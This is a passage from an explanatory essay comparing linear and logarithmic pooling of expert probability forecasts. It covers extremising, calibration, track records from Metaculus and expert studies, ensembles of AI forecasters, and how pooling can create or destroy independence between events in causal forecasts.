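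An official who receives only a pooled forecast of 10% cannot tell whether the experts disagreed or all said 10%. The standard deviation won't help her, because for a yes-or-no event it depends only on the probability. Neither pool gives a figure close to both camps' forecasts. The linear figure is half the higher forecast and 84 times the lower one, while the logarithmic figure is a twelfth of the higher forecast and 14 times the lower one.

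The linear pool barely changes with how low the lower forecast is. If the more relaxed camp had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the linear pool would still give 10%, but the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.17%. So the choice depends partly on whether the analyst trusts her experts to tell one chance in 800 from one in 80,000. O'Hagan's taxi exercise gives reason to doubt that they can, although practised forecasters may well do better.

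Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) argue in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* that people who pool forecasts should take extreme ones seriously. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%, the logarithmic pool gives about 3% and the linear pool gives about 25%. They prefer the lower figure because a forecast of 0.1% requires very strong evidence and a forecast of 50% contains no evidence either way.

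This holds if the experts are calibrated, meaning that events they give 0.1% happen about 0.1% of the time. Neyman and Roughgarden assume calibration throughout, because a single overconfident expert can otherwise make the pooled forecast badly wrong. If one expert gives an event one chance in a million, another gives it 50%, and the event happens, the logarithmic pool will have given it only 0.1%.

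Suppose the camps at 1 and 4 are both calibrated, and each camp's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap between their means would vary most if their errors were always equal and opposite, and its standard deviation would then be 1. Even in that case, a gap of 3 or more would appear only about once in 370 cases. If the errors were independent, it would appear about once in 45,000. At least one camp is therefore probably overconfident, which removes the main reason for taking extreme forecasts at face value.

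### One expert's zero is a veto

A logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' probabilities, so any expert can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. A linear pool averages them, so it includes every value that any expert finds plausible, as Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*. They interviewed eight experts about the flow of steel through the US economy to build a prior that they could update with trade statistics. Bayesian updating can't raise a probability of zero (the reason for Cromwell's rule), so a veto would have been permanent.

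Lotfi Zadeh devised an example to criticise a different rule for combining evidence, but it also applies to the logarithmic pool. One doctor gives 99% to meningitis and 1% to a brain tumour. Another gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a brain tumour. Each gives zero to the other's main diagnosis, so the products for meningitis and concussion are both zero. After rescaling, the logarithmic pool gives 100% to a brain tumour, which both doctors considered very unlikely. The linear pool, with equal weights, gives 49.5% to meningitis, 49.5% to concussion and 1% to a brain tumour.

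If the doctors hadn't given a tumour 1%, the product of their probabilities would have been zero for every diagnosis, and the logarithmic pool would have been undefined. To avoid this, an analyst might ask them to replace their zeros with small probabilities and lower the probabilities of their favourite diagnoses to compensate. The pooled forecast then depends on how small the replacements are.

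| Chance each doctor gives to the other's diagnosis | Tumour, linear pool | Tumour, logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% |
| 0.0001% | 1% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 14% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% |

A doctor who has dismissed a diagnosis has probably never thought about whether its chance is 0.1% or 0.0001%, but changing the figure from one to the other moves the chance of a tumour in the logarithmic pool from 14% to 83%.

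The same arithmetic can also give sensible results. In an example from Neyman and Roughgarden, there are three possible outcomes. One expert gives outcome 1 a 0.04% chance and splits the rest equally between the other two, and another expert does the same with outcome 2. The logarithmic pool gives outcome 3 about 95%, while the linear pool gives it 50%. The logarithmic result makes sense if each expert has strong evidence against a different outcome, just as the gardener should be the main suspect if one detective has shown that the butler was abroad and another has shown that the cook was.

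Zadeh's doctors could be in this position. If one had a reliable test that excluded concussion and the other had one that excluded meningitis, only a tumour would remain. But if each doctor dismissed the other's diagnosis because of a rival theory of the symptoms, at least one of the dismissals is worthless, and treating both as sound evidence gives the wrong answer with complete confidence. The analyst can't tell which case applies from the probabilities alone.

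### Splitting outcomes and adding evidence

Statisticians have proposed formal requirements for a good pool, including marginalisation, which the linear pool satisfies and the logarithmic pool does not. It requires that the pooled probability of an event stay the same however finely the analyst divides up the other possibilities. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) illustrates this with two people who each give a 50% chance of no rain. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives the reverse. If the analyst pools only "rain" and "no rain", both rules give no rain 50%. If she pools heavy rain, light rain and no rain, the linear pool still gives no rain 50%, but the logarithmic pool gives it about 51.5%.

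That discrepancy is harmless, but Zadeh's example of the two doctors shows how large it can get. If the hospital asks only whether the patient has a tumour, both doctors say 1%, and both pools give 1%. If it splits "no tumour" into meningitis and concussion, the logarithmic pool raises the probability of a tumour to 100%.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, note that a rule that treats each event separately is easy to apply and protects against manipulation, because whoever sets the questions cannot change the pooled chance of snow by adding hail to the list. When there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only such rules that also keep any distribution on which all the experts agree. However, a linear pool must give each expert the same weight for every event. A panel might want to trust an economist more on prices and a geologist more on reserves,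 but if the weights vary by event, the pooled probabilities may not sum to one.

External Bayesianity requires the panel to reach the same answer whether each expert updates on a new finding before the analyst pools their forecasts, or the analyst pools first and then updates the pool. Elkin and Pettigrew explain why this might matter with the example of a company board whose liability for an injury depends on how probable the board, as a group, considered it. Suppose that two directors with equal weights await a safety test. One thinks the product has a 10% chance of failing the test and, if it fails, a 20% chance of causing injuries. The other puts these chances at 40% and 70%. The product fails the test.

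- If the directors update first, they say 20% and 70%, and the linear pool is 45%.
- If the analyst pools first, the average chance of a failure is 25%. The chance of a failure followed by injuries is 2% for one director and 28% for the other, which averages 15%. Updating the pool then gives 15/25, or 60%.

If the board is liable above 50%, then under the linear pool its liability depends on whether we update the forecasts before or after pooling them. The logarithmic pool gives 43% in either order, and Dietrich and List give a short proof that the order never changes its result. Updating multiplies an expert's probability for each outcome by a number that measures how well the finding fits that outcome. The logarithmic pool raises each expert's copy of that number to the power of the expert's weight, and since the weights sum to one, the product of these powers is the original number.

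The linear pool meets this requirement in a given case only if one expert has all the weight, or the experts agree on how likely the finding was, or they agree on what it implies. Elkin and Pettigrew trace this result to Albert Madansky in 1964. It follows that no pool with more than one influential expert can treat each event separately, preserve agreement and satisfy external Bayesianity. (Both kinds of pool have a further flaw, which is that they can link events that every expert considers unrelated.)

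### Whether weights should follow the evidence

External Bayesianity is less attractive because it requires the analyst to ignore how well each expert predicted the finding. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar very likely won yesterday, and Fang thinks she very likely lost. A newspaper then reports that she won. Daniel now has a better record than Fang, so he should presumably get more weight in a forecast of today's race.

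The linear pool makes this adjustment automatically if the analyst updates the pool itself. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, gave the rule in 1968. If expert *i* has weight *wᵢ* and gave the evidence *E* a probability of *pᵢ*(*E*), the new weight is

*wᵢ′* = *wᵢpᵢ*(*E*) / (*w*₁*p*₁(*E*) + … + *wₙpₙ*(*E*)).

The first director gave the test failure a probability of 0.1 and the second gave it 0.4, so their equal weights become 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 and 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. The 60% is therefore 20% of 20% plus 80% of 70%. If they had also given a second finding probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the weights would become about 0.06 and 0.94. An analyst who asks the directors for fresh forecasts after each finding and weights them equally each time removes all the credit that the second director has earned.

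In a logarithmic pool the weights stay fixed when new data arrive, which makes a large difference for rival camps. Suppose a measurement of the quantity, with an error standard deviation of 1, gives 3.5. This reading is about 11 times as likely under camp B's forecast as under camp A's, so in the linear pool camp B's weight rises from 50% to 92%. The two peaks also move a little, from 1 and 4 to 1.5 and 3.9. In the logarithmic pool, the single peak moves from 2.5 to 2.7. Strong evidence for camp B over camp A therefore only slightly shifts the logarithmic pool's forecast, a compromise that neither camp supported.

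Fixed weights must also be based on something other than the evidence on the question. De Carvalho and colleagues tried three methods on four experts who had estimated the chance that a piece of equipment would survive. Choosing the weights that made the pool as uninformative as possible gave one expert 100% of the weight. Choosing those that kept the pool closest to the experts overall gave the same expert 96%. Treating the weights as uncertain and learning them from test results gave each expert between 23% and 26%. The pooled distributions were similar anyway, because the experts' estimates were all between 70% and 95%. The weights would matter much more for the camps at 1 and 4, because the whole logarithmic curve moves with the weighted average of their means.

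### What each rule assumes

The linear pool is correct for someone who thinks that one camp has the right distribution but doesn't know which. A camp's weight is then the probability that it is right, and Raiffa's rule is the ordinary way to update those probabilities on new evidence. If each camp stands for a model, this is the model averaging that Draper describes.

The logarithmic pool suits experts who understand a question in the same way but each hold part of the evidence. Independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds, but the pool averages the experts' log-odds, so it counts each expert's evidence only in part. Dietrich and List argue that the logarithmic pool is justified when the experts have the same information and interpret it differently. For experts whose information is entirely separate, they recommend multiplying the probabilities and rescaling, without the root that the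 logarithmic pool takes. This can produce a more extreme answer than any expert gave.

The linear pool is the better default for rival camps, if the analyst shows the whole pooled distribution instead of its mean. Two groups that explain the same data with incompatible theories do not have complementary information, and usually at least one theory is wrong. This situation fits the linear pool's assumption better than the logarithmic pool's. The two rules' scores on questions with known answers are a separate matter, since most such questions do not involve rival camps.

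Both camps could be wrong, and the truth could lie near 2.5, where the linear pool puts almost no probability. An analyst who takes this possibility seriously has a third model in mind and can give it a weight. If she gave 10% to a bell curve centred on 2.5 with the same standard deviation, and 45% to each camp, the linear pool would put about 9% between 2 and 3. She could defend that figure, whereas the 68% in the logarithmic pool comes from the multiplication and doesn't reflect anyone's judgement that the truth is in the middle.

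### The right answer may be outside the experts' range

On a yes-or-no question, both pools give a probability between the lowest and highest forecasts. Some philosophers think this is a mistake. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case from David Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident of the right dose of a drug, and then learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of the same dose. Any average would lower the doctor's confidence, but the colleague's opinion seems to be a reason to raise it.

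*Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson 2021) gives an example in which averaging two experts' forecasts gives the wrong answer. Carmen has an urn with 25 white marbles and 25 black ones, and secretly marks one of them. She puts the marked marble in a jar with nine others drawn at random, and shows the jar to Ivy, who counts seven white marbles and reports a 70% chance that the marked one is white. Carmen then replaces the nine unmarked marbles with a new random nine and shows the jar to Zack, who also counts seven white and reports 70%. Someone who hears both reports should multiply the odds, 7 to 3 and 7 to 3, to get 49 to 9, which is a probability of 84%. No weighted average of 70% and 70% can produce that.

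The answer depends on how the experts' evidence is related. In another version, one expert sees all 20 marbles in a jar and the other sees only 10 of them, and the listener doesn't know who saw more. If one reports 50% and the other 80%, the listener should believe about 80%, because the expert with the stronger view probably saw more marbles. The linear pool gives 65% and the logarithmic pool 67%. Weatherson concludes that pooling is of little use even as an approximation, and that the listener should work out what evidence the experts must have had.

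Weatherson's argument is convincing for marbles drawn from an urn, but it doesn't help much with rival camps. His advice to follow the stronger view requires an agreed starting point, such as the urn's 50%. Given forecasts of 0.12% and 20%, the stronger view is 0.12% if one starts from 50%, but 20% if one starts from one in a million, and much of the camps' disagreement may be about where to start. Weatherson also admits that he has no answer for experts who know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In models like his, which go back to the game theorist Robert Aumann, such experts would have to converge. Rival camps are often in this position, having read each other's work for years without converging.

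Defenders of pooling can also reply that a pool need not behave like one person's belief. Dietrich and List distinguish a consensus, which everyone is meant to adopt as their own opinion, from a compromise, which the members use only when acting for the group. They also separate pools that should track the truth from pools that should represent the members fairly, and think the linear pool can be justified only as fair representation. On this view, it is acceptable for a pool to give an answer that no member holds, or to fail to add up the members' evidence.

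This is a good defence of a number meant to summarise a panel. A newspaper reporting what Ivy and Zack think should print 70%, because 84% would misreport them. But the defence is poor when someone will act on the number, since a listener who has to bet on the marble should use 84%. An official who asks a panel for "the probability" usually wants a number to act on, and an analyst who gives her a summary of the panel's opinions instead should tell her so.

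## How pooled forecasts have scored when the answer became known

Most people who pool forecasts do so because pools have done well on questions whose answers later became known. The best rule seems to differ from one record to another. The linear pool has done much better than quantile averaging when experts estimated quantities, but worse than the logarithmic pool when crowds forecast events. Much of the difference comes from whether the forecasters were overconfident or underconfident.

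### Linear pools of calibrated forecasts are too wide

An analyst can test a series of forecasts by recording the percentile at which each true value fell in its forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, the true value falls below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, below the 50th half of the time, and so on. If they are too wide, the true values cluster around the middle percentiles, and if they are too narrow, too many fall in the extreme ones.

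Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that a linear pool of calibrated experts is too wide unless the experts always agree. The true value's percentile in the pool is the weighted average of its percentiles in the experts' distributions. Unless the experts' percentiles always match, this average varies less than they do, so the pool's percentiles bunch around the middle.

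Suppose that a river's flow is the sum of the flows of two tributaries, which vary independently along bell curves of the same width. Two hydrologists each measure a different tributary and forecast the river's flow. Both are calibrated, but their linear pool's 90% range would contain the true flow 99% of the time. The true flow falls below the pool's 5th percentile only when its percentiles in the two forecasts average less than 5. Those percentiles are independent, so the chance of this is 0.5%, and the flow has the same chance of exceeding the 95th percentile. The logarithmic pool's 90% range is also too wide, and would contain the true flow 98% of the time. Adding the two measurements would give the exact flow. Gneiting and Ranjan agree that combining the experts' information is ideal, but this is rarely possible, since experts often can't say exactly what their opinions are based on.

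The proof is not a reason to reject the linear pool when two camps' forecasts are centred on 1 and 4, because those forecasts can hardly both be calibrated. If the experts' own distributions are too narrow, the extra width that pooling adds helps, and Gneiting and Ranjan think this partly explains why the linear pool has done so well in practice.

### Forty-nine expert studies with known answers

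In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Roger Cooke compared three rules for pooling forecasts, using 49 studies conducted since 2006. The 530 experts in these studies had also answered 580 calibration questions, which came from their own fields and had known answers. Cooke measured statistical accuracy as the probability that an accurate forecaster would fit the answers at least as badly as the forecaster being scored. Of the experts, 140 (26%) passed at the usual 5% threshold.

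| | Linear pool, equal weights | Linear pool, weights based on performance | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies in which the pool failed at the 5% level | 2 | 3 | 28 |
| Studies in which it failed at the 0.1% level | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Average informativeness (higher is narrower) | 0.49 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Typical error of the median, relative to the true value | 43% | 38% | 63% |

A perfectly calibrated pool would fail the 5% test by chance in two or three of the 49 studies, so the equal-weight linear pool did about as well as possible on this test. However, each study had only 7 to 21 calibration questions, too few to reliably detect a pool whose distributions are moderately too wide. The linear pool's low informativeness suggests that its distributions may have been too wide.

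The typical errors in the table are geometric means. The plain average error was 3.8 times the true value for the equal-weight linear pool and 1,472 times for quantile averaging. If four experts give medians of about 10 and a fifth gives 10,000, quantile averaging produces a median of about 2,000, while the linear pool's median stays near 10.

Performance weights gave the best combination of accuracy and informativeness in 40 studies. This comparison is biased in their favor, because Cooke derived the weights from the same calibration questions he then used to score the pools.

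Two of the studies come closest to testing pooling across rival camps, because the experts' 90% ranges often did not overlap. Quantile averaging scored a respectable 0.45 for accuracy in one study and about 0.0000000002 in the other. The linear pool did well in both, scoring 0.70 and 0.88. The experts were about equally informative in the two studies, but the true values fell in different places relative to their ranges. Cooke concludes that nobody could have anticipated quantile averaging's failure without knowing the answers.

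### Yes-or-no questions and extremising

The most common score for forecasts of events is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested pools on forecasts from over 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical questions. The logarithmic pool beat both the linear pool and the median, and an extremised version of the logarithmic pool did best. Extremising pushes a pooled probability away from 50%, here by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor *a* greater than 1:

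pooled log-odds = *a* · (average of the experts' log-odds).

Extremising by a factor of 2 turns two forecasts of 70% into 84%, which is the right answer for Ivy and Zack, who each saw a different sample from Carmen's urn. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) attributes the success of extremising to such differences in information. Forecasters who read different articles about an election each have part of the evidence, so their average is less extreme than the forecast of someone who had read everything.

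The size of the correction is hard to settle in advance. In Satopää and colleagues' data, the best factor was between about 1.2 and 3.9. An alternative is to correct each person's forecasts before pooling them. Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, found that doing this and then averaging the log-odds improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and gave better forecasts on 86% of the problems.

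Neyman and Roughgarden say that the logarithmic pool does very well on real data, citing Satopää and colleagues and a 2021 analysis by Sevilla. Sevilla's analysis used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast public events. The Brier scores for 899 resolved questions are as follows.

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.130 |
| More weight on recent forecasts | 0.122 | 0.116 |
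| More weight on recent forecasts, extremised | 0.112 | 0.111 |

The logarithmic pool scores best in every row, but the choice of weights matters about twice as much as the choice of rule. The logarithmic pool's advantage also nearly disappears after extremising. It probably did better because it usually gives more extreme forecasts than the linear pool, and Metaculus forecasters used to be underconfident. By the site's own measure, they were about 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% afterwards. On 330 more recent questions, the two pools scored 0.094 and 0.090.

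The extremised scores also look better than they should, because the factors (1.6 for the linear pool and 1.55 for the logarithmic pool) were the best in hindsight. A factor of 2.5 barely changed the logarithmic pool's Brier score but worsened its score on a rule that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Extremising therefore corrects the underconfidence of a particular crowd at a particular time, and an analyst needs past questions from the same crowd to know how much to extremise.

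### Pools of AI forecasters

Language models can now answer thousands of forecasting questions, which makes pools much easier to test. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one such system, pooled ten forecasts for each of 1,610 questions. The mean had a Brier score of 0.1140 and the median 0.1138, both substantially better than a single forecast chosen at random.

This gain is partly guaranteed by arithmetic. For any question and any outcome,

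average Brier score of the forecasters = Brier score of their linear pool + variance of their forecasts.

If two forecasters say 10% and 50% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.53. Their linear pool is 30%, which scores 0.49, and the difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts. The linear pool therefore beats the average of its members' scores whenever they disagree, and by more when they disagree more. The logarithmic pool has a similar guarantee on the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Neyman and Roughgarden note that no other pool guarantees as large an improvement on that score over trusting a random expert.

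*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that the logarithmic pool has no such guarantee on the Brier score but is less affected by failed runs. If four runs of a model give 95% and a fifth crashes and is recorded as 50%, the linear pool falls by 9 percentage points and the logarithmic pool by 4.

It is harder for a pool to beat the best available single forecaster than to beat the average of its members. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, using ForecastBench, which collects unresolved questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and datasets and scores forecasts once the answers are known. They divided 70 AI forecasters into 16 comparison groups, some of them overlapping, with over 1,000 shared questions each. They then tried 1,121 pairs that excluded the strongest forecaster in the group, combining each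 pair's forecasts with a linear formula whose coefficients they learned from separate training data. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest forecaster, and in all 16 at least one pair came within 5% of its score. These are the best results from about 70 pairs per group, so a typical pair may have done considerably worse.

Adding more forecasters did not reliably help, perhaps because they tend to make the same mistakes. Peng and colleagues cite 2026 work by Aitchison and others, who found that leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so a weaker model that differs from them can add more to a pool than another strong one. Rival human camps do supply variety, but in these tests variety helps when forecasters' errors partly cancel out across many questions.

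### Epidemic models and the meaning of their spread

Public health agencies often ask several teams to model the same outbreak. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, compare the two usual ways of combining the results. The linear pool treats differences between models as real uncertainty, while quantile averaging treats them as noise.

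In one example, one model predicts 100 cases with a standard deviation of 10, and another predicts 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Quantile averaging gives a bell curve centred on 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5, while the linear pool has two peaks. The chance of more than 125 cases is about 2% under quantile averaging and 8% under the linear pool, a difference that would matter to a hospital with 125 beds.

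In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, the spread between models was similar to or greater than the spread within any one model, and a typical model's projection had less than half the uncertainty of the combined projection. In the combined projection for a county with 200 hospital beds, the median peak was about the same for a two-week intervention as for remaining closed, but the chance of running out of beds was 34% with the two-week intervention and 11% with remaining closed.

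Analysts can sometimes choose between the rules by checking old forecasts, as Cooke did. But scenario projections predict what would happen under stated conditions, such as a particular vaccination campaign, and can't be scored if those conditions never occur. Howerton and colleagues advise analysts then to judge whether the differences between models are real uncertainty or noise, and to choose the rule that matches. For models that embody incompatible theories, the differences are mostly real uncertainty, so this advice favours the linear pool.

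### Track records say little about a dispute between rival models

A pool can have a good record in disputes between camps while giving a probability that neither camp believes. Suppose there are 100 disputes over whether an event will happen, and in each one camp says 10% and the other says 90%. Each camp turns out to have the better theory half the time, so the event happens in 50 cases. Both pools give 50% every time and are perfectly calibrated. Their Brier score is 0.25, while following a randomly chosen camp would average 0.41.

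This record is a good reason to bet at even odds if one has to bet on every dispute and can't tell which theory is right. But an official who faces only one dispute would learn more from hearing that the chance is either about 10% or about 90%, because she might be able to investigate which theory is right. If she could always find out and then used the better camp's forecast, her score would average 0.09, because the outcome would still go against that forecast one time in ten. The pool's score doesn't measure what she loses by hearing only the pooled number, because it depends only on that number and the outcomes.

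Most real records also cover a different kind of question. A typical Metaculus question in the comparison had about 80 forecasters, who often saw the same news, and its answer arrived soon enough to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", who have strong records of prediction. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers when it scored them. These covered near-term matters such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks. The institute found the two groups about equally accurate, so the results give little reason to trust one over the other on longer-term risks. Even if one group had clearly done better on the near-term questions, its theory of the longer-term risks might still have been wrong.

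Extremising transfers especially badly, because it assumes that the forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence. The logarithmic pool of 0.12% and 20%, the two forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI, is 1.7%. Extremising it by a factor of 2 gives 0.03%, a quarter of the less worried camp's own forecast. If the two camps have read the same arguments and reached different conclusions, they have no separate evidence to justify extremising.

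A more relevant test would use past disputes in which the experts' ranges did not overlap, and count how often the truth fell inside one group's range, between the groups, or outside all of them. Cooke's data are free to download, so this seems feasible. But the ranges alone don't show which groups held rival theories, so someone would have to find that out first.

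## Merge causal chains without inventing dependence

Many forecasts depend on several events, so the analyst has to pool the experts' beliefs about how the events are related as well as how likely each one is. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, describe an aid agency that asks two experts about the risk of famine in a region. Both experts think that a famine would require both a drought and political instability, and that these two events are independent. Suppose that one expert, a pessimist, gives each event a 90% chance, and the other, an optimist, gives each a 10% chance. Multiplying each expert's probabilities gives an 81% chance of both events for the pessimist and 1% for the optimist.

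With equal weights, the linear pool assigns a 50% probability to drought and 50% to instability. It assigns 41% to both occurring, the average of the experts' 81% and 1%, whereas two independent events with 50% chances would coincide 25% of the time. Learning of a drought therefore raises the pooled probability of instability from 50% to 41/50, or 82%, although neither expert thinks droughts affect politics.

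The extra dependence comes from doubt about which expert is right. The pessimist gave drought 90% and the optimist gave it 10%, so under Raiffa's rule a drought changes their weights from 50% each to 90% and 10%. The chance of instability after a drought is then 90% of 90% plus 10% of 10%, which is 82%.

If the experts have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and give the two events probabilities *a*₁, *b*₁ and *a*₂, *b*₂, then

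pooled chance of both − product of the pooled chances = *w*₁*w*₂(*a*₁ − *a*₂)(*b*₁ − *b*₂).

For the aid agency this is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 16 percentage points. The difference is zero only if one expert has all the weight or the experts agree about at least one of the events. It is negative if the expert who thinks drought more likely thinks instability less likely. If one expert puts drought at 90% and instability at 10%, and the other puts drought at 10% and instability at 90%, the pooled chance of both events happening is only 9%, and a drought lowers the pooled chance of instability to 18%.

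Ordinary disagreements produce much less dependence. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (2013) give the example of two people who both treat two events as independent. One puts the events at 50% each, and the other puts them at 80% and 60%. The linear pool gives a 36.5% chance that both events happen, compared with 35.75% if they were independent in the pool. The dependence becomes a serious problem when camps are far apart on several events at once.

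### A shared effect breaks the logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool keeps drought and instability independent. The pessimist gives 81% to both events happening, 9% to drought alone, 9% to instability alone and 1% to neither. The optimist gives the same combinations 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. For each combination, the square root of the product of the two probabilities is 9%, so each gets 25% after rescaling. The pool preserves independence for any two events that every expert considers independent. Each entry in an expert's table is then a number for the first event times a number for the second, and multiplying the tables and taking roots preserves that form.

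But the agency wants to know about famine, and adding it to the list can ruin the result. Suppose the experts now agree on 50% for drought and 50% for instability, still consider them independent, and agree that famine requires both. They disagree only about the chance of famine if both happen, which the pessimist puts at 90% and the optimist, who trusts local food reserves, puts at 10%.

| | Each expert | After multiplying and taking the root | Logarithmic pool |
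|---|---|---|---|
| Both drought and instability | 25% | 15% | 16.7% |
| Drought alone | 25% | 25% | 27.8% |
| Instability alone | 25% | 25% | 27.8% |
| Neither | 25% | 25% | 27.8% |

The pooled chance of a drought is about 44%, although both experts said 50%. The pooled chance of instability is 37.5% with a drought and 50% without one, although both experts consider the two unrelated. The linear pool keeps all three figures at 50% because the experts agree on them.

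The 15% is 25% multiplied by 0.6, the overlap coefficient between the experts' forecasts of famine when both events happen. The logarithmic pool lowers the probability of any circumstances in which the experts disagree about what would happen next. This seems hard to justify, since disagreement about the consequences of the weather doesn't make that weather less likely.

Pennock and Wellman prove that if every expert thinks two events are unrelated once the outcome of everything else in the model is known, the logarithmic pool preserves that independence. Suppose rainfall affects harvests and harvests affect famine. If all the experts think that rainfall adds nothing to a forecast of famine once the harvest is known, the same will be true in the pool. The result doesn't cover drought and instability, because they are unrelated only until someone knows whether there was a famine. If there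 was a famine, both experts would infer that both events had happened.

### Pool the conclusions or pool the steps

An analyst can forecast a chain of events by pooling the experts' final probabilities, or by pooling their probabilities for each step and then multiplying. Suppose an outcome requires several independent steps, and one expert gives every step a 90% probability while the other gives every step 10%.

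| Number of steps | Linear pool of the conclusions | Logarithmic pool of the conclusions | Steps pooled, then multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 41% | 17% | 25% |
| 3 | 36.5% | 4.9% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 29.5% | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 17% | 0.0007% | 0.1% |

Both pools give each step 50%, so the last column is the same for either rule. With ten steps, the choice of method changes the answer by a factor of more than 20,000. The same choice arises in arguments that reach an AI catastrophe through several steps.

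Pooling the conclusions keeps each expert's reasoning intact, so every number in the average is one that an expert would defend. But because each expert contributes only one number, the analyst can't give a climatologist more weight on drought and a political scientist more weight on instability. She also can't see which step they disagree on unless she records the steps as well.

Pooling each step separately preserves independence and allows a different weight for each speciality. However, it breaks up the experts' reasoning, because it multiplies a blend of their views on one step by a blend of their views on the next. Titus and Narayanan's sea-level forecast similarly combined one researcher's climate numbers with another's Antarctic numbers.

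The linear version of each method is an average over possible experts. Pooling the conclusions averages the pessimist's 81% and the optimist's 1%. Pooling the steps gives the same 25% as an average over four experts, who say 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Two of these don't exist, since nobody on the panel is a pessimist about drought and an optimist about instability. Whether the agency should include them depends on how likely it is that the pessimist is right about one event and the optimist about the other. If *q* is the probability that the same expert is right about both, then

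chance of both events = 9% + *q* × 32%.

A *q* of 1 gives 41%, and a *q* of one half gives 25%. If the experts' views on drought and instability come from separate bodies of evidence, being right about the weather is little evidence of being right about politics, and *q* should be near one half. If both views come from one theory, such as a belief that the region's institutions and environment are collapsing, *q* should be much closer to 1. Rival camps are usually closer to the second case, because a camp's model tends to affect its answers at every step.

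The analyst can also pool step by step and still get 41%, if she updates the weights after each step. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, the pessimist's weight rises to 90%, so the next step has an 82% chance, and 50% of 82% is 41%. If both happen, the pessimist's weight rises to about 99% and a third step has an 89% chance, so the chance of all three is 36.5%, as in the table. The usual way of pooling steps differs from pooling conclusions only because it keeps the weights fixed, regardless of how well each expert forecast the earlier steps.

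Pooling the steps has another problem when they are not independent, because the result can depend on the order in which they are pooled. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, one person gives event A a 20% chance, and gives event B 40% if A happens and 60% if it doesn't. Another gives A an 80% chance, and gives B 80% if A happens and 30% if it doesn't. Averaging step by step puts A at 50% and B at 60% if A happens, so the chance of both is 30%. If we start with B instead, the same beliefs imply chances of 56% and 70% for B, and of 14% and 91% for A if B happens. Averaging these gives 63% and 53%, so the chance of both is 33%. The linear pool of the two people's chances for both events happening is 36% in either order.

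Pennock and Wellman prove that no rule avoids this problem if it pools within each step, gives the experts' answer whenever they all agree, and lets no single expert decide everything. Their proof relies on the conflict between treating each event separately and satisfying external Bayesianity. The problem matters less in a causal forecast, where the order isn't arbitrary. If everyone agrees that the rain comes before the harvest, the analyst has a reason to start with the rain.

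### No ordinary pool preserves every shared independence

These examples raise the question of whether another formula could preserve every independence that the experts agree on. Wagner (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, notes that people have often recommended preserving these independences. The dispute goes back at least to 1977, when Robert Laddaga criticised the philosopher Keith Lehrer's proposal for reaching a consensus. Lehrer and Wagner (1983) replied in *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue*, which Pennock and Wellman list among the proofs that the linear pool can't preserve independence unless one expert has all the weight.

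Genest and Wagner (1987), in *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis*, extended the result far beyond the linear pool. They proved that no pool preserves every shared independence if three conditions hold:

- There are at least five possible outcomes.
- No single expert dictates the answer.
- The pooled probability of each outcome, before rescaling, depends only on the probabilities that the experts gave to that outcome.

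The linear and logarithmic pools both meet the last condition. Two yes-or-no events have only four possible outcomes, so the logarithmic pool could keep drought and instability independent until famine was added as a third event.

The theorem's requirement may be too strict, because it covers independence between any two events that anyone could describe, including contrived ones such as "a drought without a famine" and "instability or a good harvest". Pennock and Wellman therefore required only independence between the events that the model names. Even this weaker requirement is impossible to meet under the last two conditions if the pool must also reproduce any distribution on which all the experts agree. Without that extra condition, a rule can succeed by ignoring the experts and giving every outcome the same probability.

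The third condition is the easiest to give up. An analyst who pools the steps violates it, because her probability for drought and instability together depends on the experts' separate probabilities for drought and for instability. The theorem no longer applies, but she has to know which steps to use and which events affect which, and the experts may disagree about that too.

### Settle the causal graph, then the probabilities

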